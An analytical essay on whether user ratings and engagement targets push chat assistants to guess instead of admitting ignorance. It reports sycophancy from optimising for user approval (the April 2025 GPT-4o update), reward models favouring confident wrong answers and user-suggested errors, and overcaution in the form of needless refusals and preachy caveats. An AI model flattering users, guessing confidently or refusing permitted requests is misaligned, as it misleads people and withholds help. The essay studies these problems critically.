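A rating measures how a user felt about a reply. A company might care more about whether people keep relying on its assistant afterwards, and the evidence on that is less one-sided.

In the best-known early study of hedging, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." in 2024. According to Nahar and colleagues, first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced people's confidence in the model and their reliance on it. A hedge is meant to do this when the answer is doubtful, but a product team that saw only the drop in confidence could easily mistake it for a fault.

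In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's abstaining on some questions affects whether people accept its advice on others. They recruited 600 people online and analysed 455 after preregistered exclusions. Each person made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their choice.

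One group got advice from the AI on every decision, while the other saw only "No advice available" on two decisions, which the researchers picked at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
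| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop in the bottom row could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant, and it remained so when the researchers analysed the data in several other ways. The two effects almost exactly cancel out when weighted by the size of the groups. Wolczynski and colleagues warn that a company could therefore run an A/B test, which gives two sets of users different versions of a product, look at the average and conclude that abstention makes no difference.

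Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts taking the AI's advice rather than made them more receptive to it. When their first decision was wrong, experts whose AI always gave advice took it 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. Among experts whose AI sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 61 percent to 67 percent. The researchers think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own view. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, 2.1 rather than 2.6 on a five-point scale. But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference between the two groups needs another explanation.

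One possible explanation is the advice the comparison group received. When the other AI abstained, theirs recommended the second good option, even to people who had already picked the first. Experts may have tired of an AI that kept questioning good choices. Wolczynski and colleagues found evidence that counts against this: experts who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later. However, they checked this only for experts in the comparison group.

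Participants were told beforehand that the AI would give input only when it judged that input useful, and the researchers had refined those instructions on 360 other people. An assistant that abstains without warning might do worse. But all of this AI's advice was correct and its abstentions were random, so it could not gain trust by abstaining when it would have been wrong, as a real assistant might.

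However, the participants had agreed to make eight decisions with one AI and could not leave it for another. The experiment casts doubt on Xing's assumption that users in general dislike abstention, but not on the claim that enough of them would leave.

### A library that was too small

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month trial of AVA, an assistant for policy research that draws its answers from World Bank reports. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part, nearly all of them from outside the bank, and they were free to stop using it. AVA checks the claims in each draft answer against its library. If too few claims have support, or the sources conflict, it says that it doesn't know, gives a brief reason and suggests another way to ask.

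At first the library held about 50 reports, and AVA abstained on 40 to 70 percent of queries. On 9 July 2025 the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports. The abstention rate fell below 10 percent and stayed there until the logs end on 31 August. AVA abstained less because it had more reports to draw on, not because the team had lowered the standard of evidence for an answer. A company that wants fewer abstentions can therefore give its assistant better sources instead of making it guess, an option that Xing's argument leaves out.

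The researchers interviewed 20 users. Most welcomed the abstentions, perhaps because they might have to defend a figure in a meeting. One said that "I don't know" was already half of the answer, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Others took it as a cue to rephrase their question. But one found the phrase rude, and another said that if AVA kept doing it, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Karnatak and colleagues report that repeated abstentions in the early period led some users to turn to other tools.

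People also moved to AVA from other assistants. One interviewee did so after catching a false statement in ChatGPT's output. In the closing survey, 24 percent of AVA's users said they had used another AI service in the previous week, compared with 80 percent of people still waiting for access. Taken at face value, this means an assistant that openly abstains had drawn people away from its rivals.

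The 24 percent figure probably shouldn't be taken at face value. Only about one in nine people with access completed the survey, and they were presumably the keener ones. Interviewees also said they routinely used ChatGPT and similar tools alongside AVA, which is hard to reconcile with such a low figure.

The usage logs are less favorable, since 73.4 percent of users had one session and never came back. Karnatak and colleagues consider the 26.6 percent return rate comparable to or better than industry benchmarks for productivity apps. They compare returning users with the rest by region, employer and experience with AI, but not by how often AVA abstained from answering them. Comparing people who first tried AVA before the library expanded on 9 July with those who first tried it afterward would not isolate the effect of abstention, because the later users also got answers from a far better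 library.

### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev came closer to measuring departures by using the randomness in chatbots' replies. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request from one person and carry out an identical request from another. In one pair from the logs, two people asked an open model called Vicuna-13b for the same violent speech in the style of a gangster. The model refused one person, who left, and wrote the speech for the other, who sent another message.

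Kireyev looked for this pattern in two large public collections of chats, covering 15 models. To test whether a refusal made people less likely to send another message, Kireyev compared people who sent similar prompts, with similar scores from a tool that rates how risky a prompt is. For one model, Koala-13b, people who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points after this adjustment, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply.

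Counting a model separately for each set of chats it appears in gives 19 cases, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points in seven of the 13, and had no clear effect in the other six. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17 points, and was about 10 points for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with many more risky prompts, so the effect depends on who is asking as well as on the model.

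People using GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out the opposite. Of the follow-up messages that contained any text, 78 percent repeated or escalated the refused request. Engagement metrics would count these people as active users, even though most were trying to get around the refusal.

These results cover only refusals, and only for prompts that the risk tool scored above a low cut-off, so they may not apply to abstention. For plain factual questions, measuring whether users send another message could even make abstention look better than answering, because someone who learns the boiling point of acetone has no reason to write again, while someone who gets "I don't know" may well rephrase. Users who stop sending messages in one chat may also return to the assistant later the same day.

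Older evidence on longer absences comes from a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot by Li, Yeh and colleagues. Kireyev cites their finding that about 45 percent of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. Ninety percent followed three failures or fewer. These figures offer limited support for Xing because they cover only people who left. Without knowing how many others met the same failures and stayed, we can't tell how much the failures contributed. A bank's chatbot that gets stuck on a request is also different from one that explains what it doesn't know.

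### What would settle it

Kireyev writes that nobody had previously measured, on any production model, whether refusals make users disengage and by how much. Kireyev's estimates provide a first measurement, but only within a single conversation. They do not link abstention to people leaving an assistant for good, and neither do the experiments by Nahar and Wolczynski and their colleagues, whose participants had no rival assistant to switch to. Xing's prediction is therefore still untested. The ratings make it plausible that "I don't know" puts users off, but they don't show that it would drive most of them away.

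They also cover only half of the comparison in the thousand-question example, where the outcome depended on whether wrong answers or abstentions drove more people away. Nahar and colleagues' participants disliked abstentions more than false answers, but they never faced the consequences of a false one. A person who has paid a fine because of a chatbot's mistake might feel differently, and so might a person who never finds out about it.

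A company could measure both halves by giving randomly chosen groups of users assistants with different confidence thresholds, then comparing how many people in each group still used the assistant a month or two later. It would have to look at confident and less confident users separately, or the effects might cancel out as they did in the finance experiment. Kireyev points out that experiments with safety refusals are ethically awkward, because some users would have to receive the risky answers that the policy exists to prevent. Experiments with abstention on everyday questions don't have this problem. OpenAI already tracks return visits to ChatGPT, so it has most of what it would need to run one.

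## How user ratings and return visits shaped ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Because the problem was flattery rather than guessing, the case is only indirect evidence about whether commercial pressure discourages assistants from saying they do not know. But it is the best public record of how clicks and return visits change an assistant's answers.

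### From a click to a new model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account of that update, explains how OpenAI trains new versions. The model first learns from example answers. It then writes responses to many prompts, and the company scores each response with several reward signals, numbers that make similar responses more or less likely in future. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. A response that scores badly on one signal can still score well overall, depending on how much weight the company gives each signal.

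Developers learn what users like from their clicks. A user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or sees two responses side by side and picks one. Most responses never get a click, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would have clicked. It can score any response, including ones no user has seen.

For side-by-side choices, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of reward models, uses, each response has a score r, and the chance that people prefer response A to response B is

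P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response with a lead of 1 wins 73 percent of comparisons, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88 percent. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula does not measure truth, so a false answer scores low only if people tend to reject it.

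Suppose users see the same answer in two versions, one stated flatly and one that begins "I'm not certain, but". They prefer the confident version 60 percent of the time when they notice no error and 10 percent of the time when they do. The answer is wrong half the time, and users notice a fifth of the errors, so they notice an error in one comparison out of ten. The confident version's share of wins is therefore

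0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

The confident version wins 55 percent of comparisons even though half of its answers are wrong, and the formula gives it a score about 0.2 higher. Users would have to notice more than two-fifths of the errors before the hedged version won. A reward model could learn to favor hedged answers on subjects where people catch mistakes, such as their own line of work, but it would still favor confident answers on subjects they know little about, where they most need the warning.

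Training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. In one common method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the developer trains it to write more like the highest-scoring one. If the responses differed only in confidence, this method would pick the confident one every time, even if raters preferred it only 55 percent of the time. But real responses differ in many other ways, and developers usually penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point, so a lead of 0.2 would mostly matter when the responses otherwise scored about the same.

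Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI runs its own tests and has experienced staff try it. It then gives the version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they prefer in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they use it.

### Hearts at Meta

OpenAI's account gives no numbers for any of these steps, but Meta has published some for its own chatbot, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on the heart emoji that users could attach to a reply. About 0.1 percent of messages got a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, so a correct answer that got no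 reaction counted the same as a bad one.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chat model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28 percent. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. When the researchers pushed too hard for hearts, the model began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores also fell, and helpfulness fell further with the 0.3 weight.

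The reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal even when it is appropriate. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. This is direct evidence that user clicks can count against a non-answer in a company's training system. The evidence concerns refusals, but honest admissions of ignorance probably attract few heart reactions too. A safety reward would not protect those admissions, so a company that wanted to protect them would need another reward.

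Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. Han and colleagues compared people's first-day ratings with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the heart ratio was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying, and the same rise in the thumbs-down ratio with 7 percent lower odds. For someone with a 30 percent chance of staying, 7 percent lower odds would reduce that chance to about 28.5 percent. Even that may overstate the effect of a bad rating, since people who dislike a chatbot are likely both to press thumbs-down and to leave.

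The reward model was also good enough to replace some testing on users. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block a version before any user sees it, but only alongside checks on factual accuracy and other qualities. Return visits were harder to predict this way because they depend on much more than a single reply.

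### The April 2025 update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the product. This was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

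That month engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the Times nor OpenAI has said how large these effects were.

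The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before HH was released, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the usual term for flattery and excessive agreement, and that some testers merely felt the model was slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the employees' account makes the decision to release harder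 to excuse.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results on its other tests and happy users against the unease of its own experts. It sided with the users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

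That version, known internally as GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company kept it because it had improved at math, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Few of these cases can be blamed on HH alone, because it was the default for only a few days, and OpenAI has said it is unclear how far its chatbot causes such crises.

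It is also uncertain how much of the flattery came from ratings. Employees who investigated told the Times that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who said the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what was supposedly that prompt. According to Fortune (2025), it included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI's first fix was a new system prompt, which suggests the old one contributed to the problem or at least did little to restrain it.

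### Head-to-head choices and a target for daily users

User ratings had shaped GPT-4o from the start, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, although OpenAI's account might suggest they were new in April 2025. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two responses and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal using a method staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

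People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on Chatbot Arena, it did far better than the company expected. OpenAI's own dashboards also showed a rise in daily users, which one person described as "like a 'wow' bump".

Engineers kept using the signal in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. One person described the method as training a model to copy users' preferences and then using it to "max out the score". OpenAI says that after the April episode it adjusted its training so that user feedback could not have too much influence. It kept using the signal, and in a December 2025 memo Altman asked for "better use" of it.

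Return visits also remained a goal. OpenAI designed GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, to be less agreeable, and many users found it cold. In October Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his announcement linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

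OpenAI also missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and was struggling to keep subscribers. None of these reports describes a target for how often ChatGPT should answer. A team could gain 5 percent more daily users through faster replies or better images without changing how often ChatGPT says it does not know.

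Some of the pressure to restore the old personality may have come from a small group. After complaints about GPT-5, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose it each day (Fortune, 2026). That could still be about 100,000 people, many of them very attached to the model.

### What flattery can imply about abstention

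The GPT-4o case shows that optimizing for ratings made a chatbot more flattering, but not that it made the chatbot guess more. OpenAI has not published how often HH or earlier versions abstained, so HH may have been no more likely to guess than GG.

The case shows that favorable user data could override expert doubts at OpenAI. The same process could have let through an update that guessed more, if users liked it. OpenAI's safeguards against guessing were also weak. It writes that it used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches directly. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination and reliability problems as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good.

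Users would also find guessing harder to catch than flattery. They recognized the flattery within two days because they knew the praise for their business ideas was exaggerated. Most readers can't tell that a birthday is false or a legal rule is invented. An update that only guessed more often might therefore never draw the public complaints that made OpenAI act so quickly in April.

On the other hand, ratings may have less influence on factual answers than on tone. Meta's hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly, so they carry little information about how to handle an obscure question. Thumbs-down clicks are probably more informative, since OpenAI says they usually mean that something went wrong, and at least some must be responses to false answers. OpenAI could check its own data to see whether users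 click thumbs-down more often on "I don't know" than on errors.

Flattery and guessing overlap when a user suggests a wrong answer and the assistant goes along with it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five openly available reward models, using only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to drop a correct answer to please the user, which is dishonest but different from answering when it should say it does not know.

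### Whether reward models mark down doubt

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging directly. They wrote answers to questions in math, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning in two ways, one starting "The answer is..." and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Ideally, a reward model with knowledge of the subject would rank the plain correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

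When a confident answer and a hedged one made the same wrong claim, all five models tended to score the confident one higher. Their accuracy at picking a right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer was hedged. An assistant trained on these scores would often be rewarded more for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

Four of the five open models are recent and near the top of a public ranking, so the bias is not limited to older models. But the largest has only 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI may use something quite different. The test also covers only one form of hedging and no outright abstentions.

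At least part of the bias against hedged answers seems easy to remove. The researchers compared a model's internal activity on hedged and plain answers, found the pattern that distinguished them and subtracted it. Afterwards the models penalized hedging less. They still scored plain answers higher on questions they had originally ranked correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on those they had ranked incorrectly. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent. A company could therefore reduce this bias without making its reward model noticeably worse at other things.

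The correction was less reliable for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the label a model scored highest matched its chance of being right. The best unmodified model reached a correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. Removing the bias at full strength raised one model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered another's from 0.27 to 0.10, apparently because it also removed useful information about the right level of confidence. Removing it at half strength helped the second model too, so a developer would have to tune the correction for each model.

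The bias probably starts with the people who rate answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the human choices in preference-training datasets and found that raters were biased against uncertain language. The study argues that training on these choices makes models reluctant to express doubt, which leads users to rely on them too much. Raters have good reason to prefer an unhedged answer when it is right, because a needless hedge makes it less useful. The preference becomes a problem when they reward unhedged answers without being able to tell whether they are right.

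However, preference training does not always reduce abstention. In the Tülu 3 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, it tended to raise the abstention rate on unanswerable questions. A developer can choose training examples in which the preferred response admits ignorance, or pay experts to check the facts before choosing a response. Ratings from ChatGPT users who pick between two responses have neither safeguard, so the source of the ratings may matter more than the training method.

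### OpenAI's statements on engagement and advertising

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That change could also reduce guessing. In the invented example, users noticed only a fifth of the errors when they made their choice. If they had rated the answer a month later, after acting on it, they might have noticed more than two-fifths, enough for the hedged version to win. But someone would have to ask them, and many errors would still go unnoticed. Meta found that signals arriving long after a reply are hard to connect to it.

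In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared more about whether users finished their tasks than how long they spent in ChatGPT, and that less time is often a sign that the product worked. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. The company argued that its interests match those of its users, because people who get real help will come back and subscribe.

Giving up time spent as a goal, however, does not remove the pressure to increase return visits. An assistant that answers everything quickly might keep sessions short and still bring people back every day. OpenAI's August statement is therefore compatible with the goal, two months later, of increasing daily users by 5 percent, and it offers little reassurance that ChatGPT will not guess when it does not know.

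Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want people to return. Altman had once called ads a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced a test of ads below answers for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. The company promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would put trust ahead of revenue. It also repeated that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

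OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after their launch. By October ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). An extra visit from someone on the free plan can now earn OpenAI money, whereas before ads it mostly cost the company money unless that person later subscribed.

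Ads don't obviously reward guessing over saying "I don't know" within a single conversation. According to an OpenAI help page, advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. The Next Web notes that paying by the click ties revenue to engagement, but that is engagement with the ad, and a user might be just as likely to click on an ad below "I don't know". OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from health and politics, where a confident guess could do a lot of harm. Advertising is more likely to create pressure to guess through the number of visits.

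Outsiders have few ways to check these promises. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Without the weights on OpenAI's reward signals or the results of its A/B tests, outsiders must rely mainly on what the company says about each new model and how that model behaves.

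## How OpenAI cut refusals and caveats in ChatGPT's default models

On Monday 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other work. Google was catching up. Its assistant, Gemini, had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and its newest model had beaten OpenAI's on various benchmarks (eWeek, *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*, 2025). ChatGPT was still ahead, with more than 800 million users a week. But OpenAI was burning through cash and counting on raising another $100 billion (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, 2025), and it needed more subscription revenue to satisfy investors.

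Altman put keeping users ahead of earning more from them, at least for a while. He delayed several projects that might have brought in money, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health, though OpenAI announced its ad test the following month.

### What the memo asked for

Outsiders know the memo only through press reports. According to the Wall Street Journal, it said ChatGPT should "answer a wider range of questions". Vice reproduced the Journal's full sentence, which shows that the words are the newspaper's paraphrase and not necessarily Altman's own. The sentence also lists better personalization and greater speed and reliability.

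A wider range of questions could mean questions ChatGPT had refused for safety reasons, questions it had said it couldn't answer, or kinds of task it could not yet do. "Reliability" might mean fewer false statements, but because it appears next to "speed", it could easily mean fewer outages.

*Inside OpenAI’s Code Red*, from the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, lists fewer refusals of harmless requests among five priorities in Altman's memo, but quotes none of the memo's text. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), which summarizes a report by The Information, mentions personalization, image generation, speed and reliability, but not refusals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman did not specify which fixes should come first. The newsletter may still be right, because the news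 reports were also summaries and OpenAI's next few releases fit its account. But a request to stop refusing harmless questions would concern safety rules, and none of these reports says that Altman asked for fewer admissions of ignorance.

Altman also called, apparently in the same memo, for "better use" of users' choices between pairs of responses, and this may matter more. If users tend to choose an answer over "I don't know", relying more on their choices would discourage ChatGPT from admitting ignorance, even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

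### Archery, baseball and dating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant three months later, on 3 March 2026. It uses the name "Instant" for the quick-reply models that handle most ChatGPT conversations, and "Thinking" for models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI said users had told it that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy, especially on sensitive topics. It said that benchmarks don't always pick up these problems, but that they determine whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating.

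This complaint from users looks well founded, though user feedback had also led OpenAI to the flattering GPT-4o update. In OpenAI's archery example, GPT-5.2 Instant agrees to help with the physics, then declines to do calculations aimed at hitting a real target. It offers to use made-up numbers, or to help with a game or a story, and gives the standard formulas anyway. The reply ends with a question about whether the user is interested in real archery. OpenAI describes the fault as a long preamble and notes that the model "eventually answers the question".

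GPT-5.3 Instant skips the preamble and requests the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass, the distance and the wind. It calculates that an arrow leaving at 91 meters per second would fly about 845 meters without air resistance, and adds that real arrows fly only 200 to 350 meters. The newer model has dropped the warning about weapons, but it still requests missing information and includes a caveat when a number would otherwise mislead.

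In the announcement's examples, neither model admits that it doesn't know something. OpenAI promised fewer "dead ends" and "caveats", terms broad enough to include such admissions, but the passage is about refusals and moralizing. OpenAI also promised less "overly declarative phrasing". This probably refers to style rather than overconfidence, because OpenAI later gives "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of the proclamations it wanted to cut.

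One example does involve a factual error. Asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant gives Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the offseason before. GPT-5.3 Instant gives Kyle Tucker's $240 million deal with the Los Angeles Dodgers, introduced as "the clear answer". OpenAI calls the older response "staler", though it was wrong, and says the new model is better at combining web results with its existing knowledge. Neither response expressed doubt, so the improvement came from finding the right answer rather than from removing caveats.

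In another example from the post, GPT-5.3 Instant's reply to "why can't i find love in san francisco" includes the claim that the user is moving to New York soon, though the published question doesn't mention a move. ChatGPT can use details from earlier conversations, so the claim may be true, but a reader of the post can't tell whether it is a hallucination. OpenAI presented the reply as an improvement because it left out the older model's reassurance that "you're not broken".

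### Fewer errors, by percentages

The March announcement gives no figure for the drop in refusals or caveats, but it gives four for the drop in hallucinations. OpenAI published similar hallucination figures with its next two releases. Each percentage in this table is the reduction from the comparison model's error rate.

| Model | Compared with | High-stakes questions | Conversations users had flagged |
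|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March | Earlier models | 26.8% with web, 19.7% without | 22.5% with web, 9.6% without |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Over 60% | About 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% |

High-stakes questions are difficult questions about medicine, law and finance. In the flagged conversations, users of older models had reported a factual error. The May figures come from OpenAI's launch announcement, as The Verge (2026) reported them. The August figures come from a system card, which a developer publishes at a model's release to report its tests and known faults.

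These are all relative reductions. A fall of 26.8 percent could mean going from 10 errors in a hundred to about seven, or from one in a hundred to 0.73, and the March post does not give the starting rate. Absolute figures that Aigazine, an AI news site, took from the GPT-5.2 system card give a rough idea of the scale, though they cover the slower Thinking models on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking made at least one major error in 5.8 percent of responses, compared with 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking, a fall of about a third, or three responses in every hundred. The rate for the older GPT-5 Thinking was 7.3 percent, so errors had become more common with GPT-5.1.

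In March, errors on the flagged conversations, which had prompted complaints, fell by more than a fifth when GPT-5.3 Instant could search the web, but by less than a tenth when it relied on memory. Even the smaller drop may overstate the new model's improvement. If OpenAI picks conversations because an older model got them wrong, a new model that is equally error-prone overall will tend to do better on them because it makes different mistakes.

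GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default on 5 May. In the test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a separate language model with web access checks each response for factual errors. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. It chose prompts likely to cause hallucinations, and warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT makes errors in ordinary use. A third set of prompts represents typical fact-heavy conversations, and the new model improved on all three sets.

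In August, OpenAI split the default in two. According to its system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan got GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, while Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna improved as much as Sol on high-stakes questions but only about half as much on the other two sets of prompts. A free user asking about an old film or a local fence law would probably see more errors than a Plus or Pro subscriber, though both would see fewer than in the spring.

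If the tests stayed the same, the reductions compound. Based on the March figures with web access, Luna would make about 86 percent fewer errors on high-stakes questions than the models before GPT-5.3 Instant, and about 66 percent fewer on flagged conversations. These estimates are rough because OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grading between tests. But the reported gains are large enough that some inconsistency would not eliminate them, and they show no sign that cutting caveats made ChatGPT less accurate overall.

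### Shorter answers contain fewer claims

In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that the August version of Sol would be "more reliable with facts" and give more focused answers. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, cites OpenAI's figure that responses with at least one factual error were about 68 percent less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Some of that drop could come from the more focused answers, since a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

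Shorter responses probably explain little of the fall in the share of responses containing an error. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, Sol's responses were 21 percent shorter than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, averaging 1,514 characters against 1,922. If a response makes 20 claims, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, it has about a 33 percent chance of containing an error. Cutting it to 16 claims lowers that chance to about 28 percent, a reduction of only a sixth. In May, changes in length would have raised the share of responses with errors if the factual tests resembled HealthBench, because GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer health answers than GPT-5.3 Instant had.

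Sol also wrote less and did better on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, with a length-adjusted score of 55.0 out of 100, up from 51.4. Luna scored 53.3. A model that had cut only useful warnings should have lost points, unless better answers elsewhere made up for the loss.

### What the safety scores leave out

OpenAI promised fewer refusals in March, but the main safety score in its May and August system cards is the share of responses without forbidden material, not the rate of refusals. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, just as a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no factual errors.

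In May, GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore (0.70, down from 0.87) and on sexual content (0.81, down from 0.86). OpenAI found both drops statistically significant. In August, Sol again did worse on those two categories than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant it replaced, which OpenAI had updated in June. These drops might be the price of a model that refuses less. They might also have nothing to do with refusals of harmless requests, which these scores do not measure. (The tests also leave out the extra filters that OpenAI applies in ChatGPT itself.)

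In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI calls this a "Pareto improvement", meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. The March announcement lacked this comparison. If the result holds up, it weakens the idea that OpenAI had to give up safety to make its models more willing to answer, at least where refusals are concerned.

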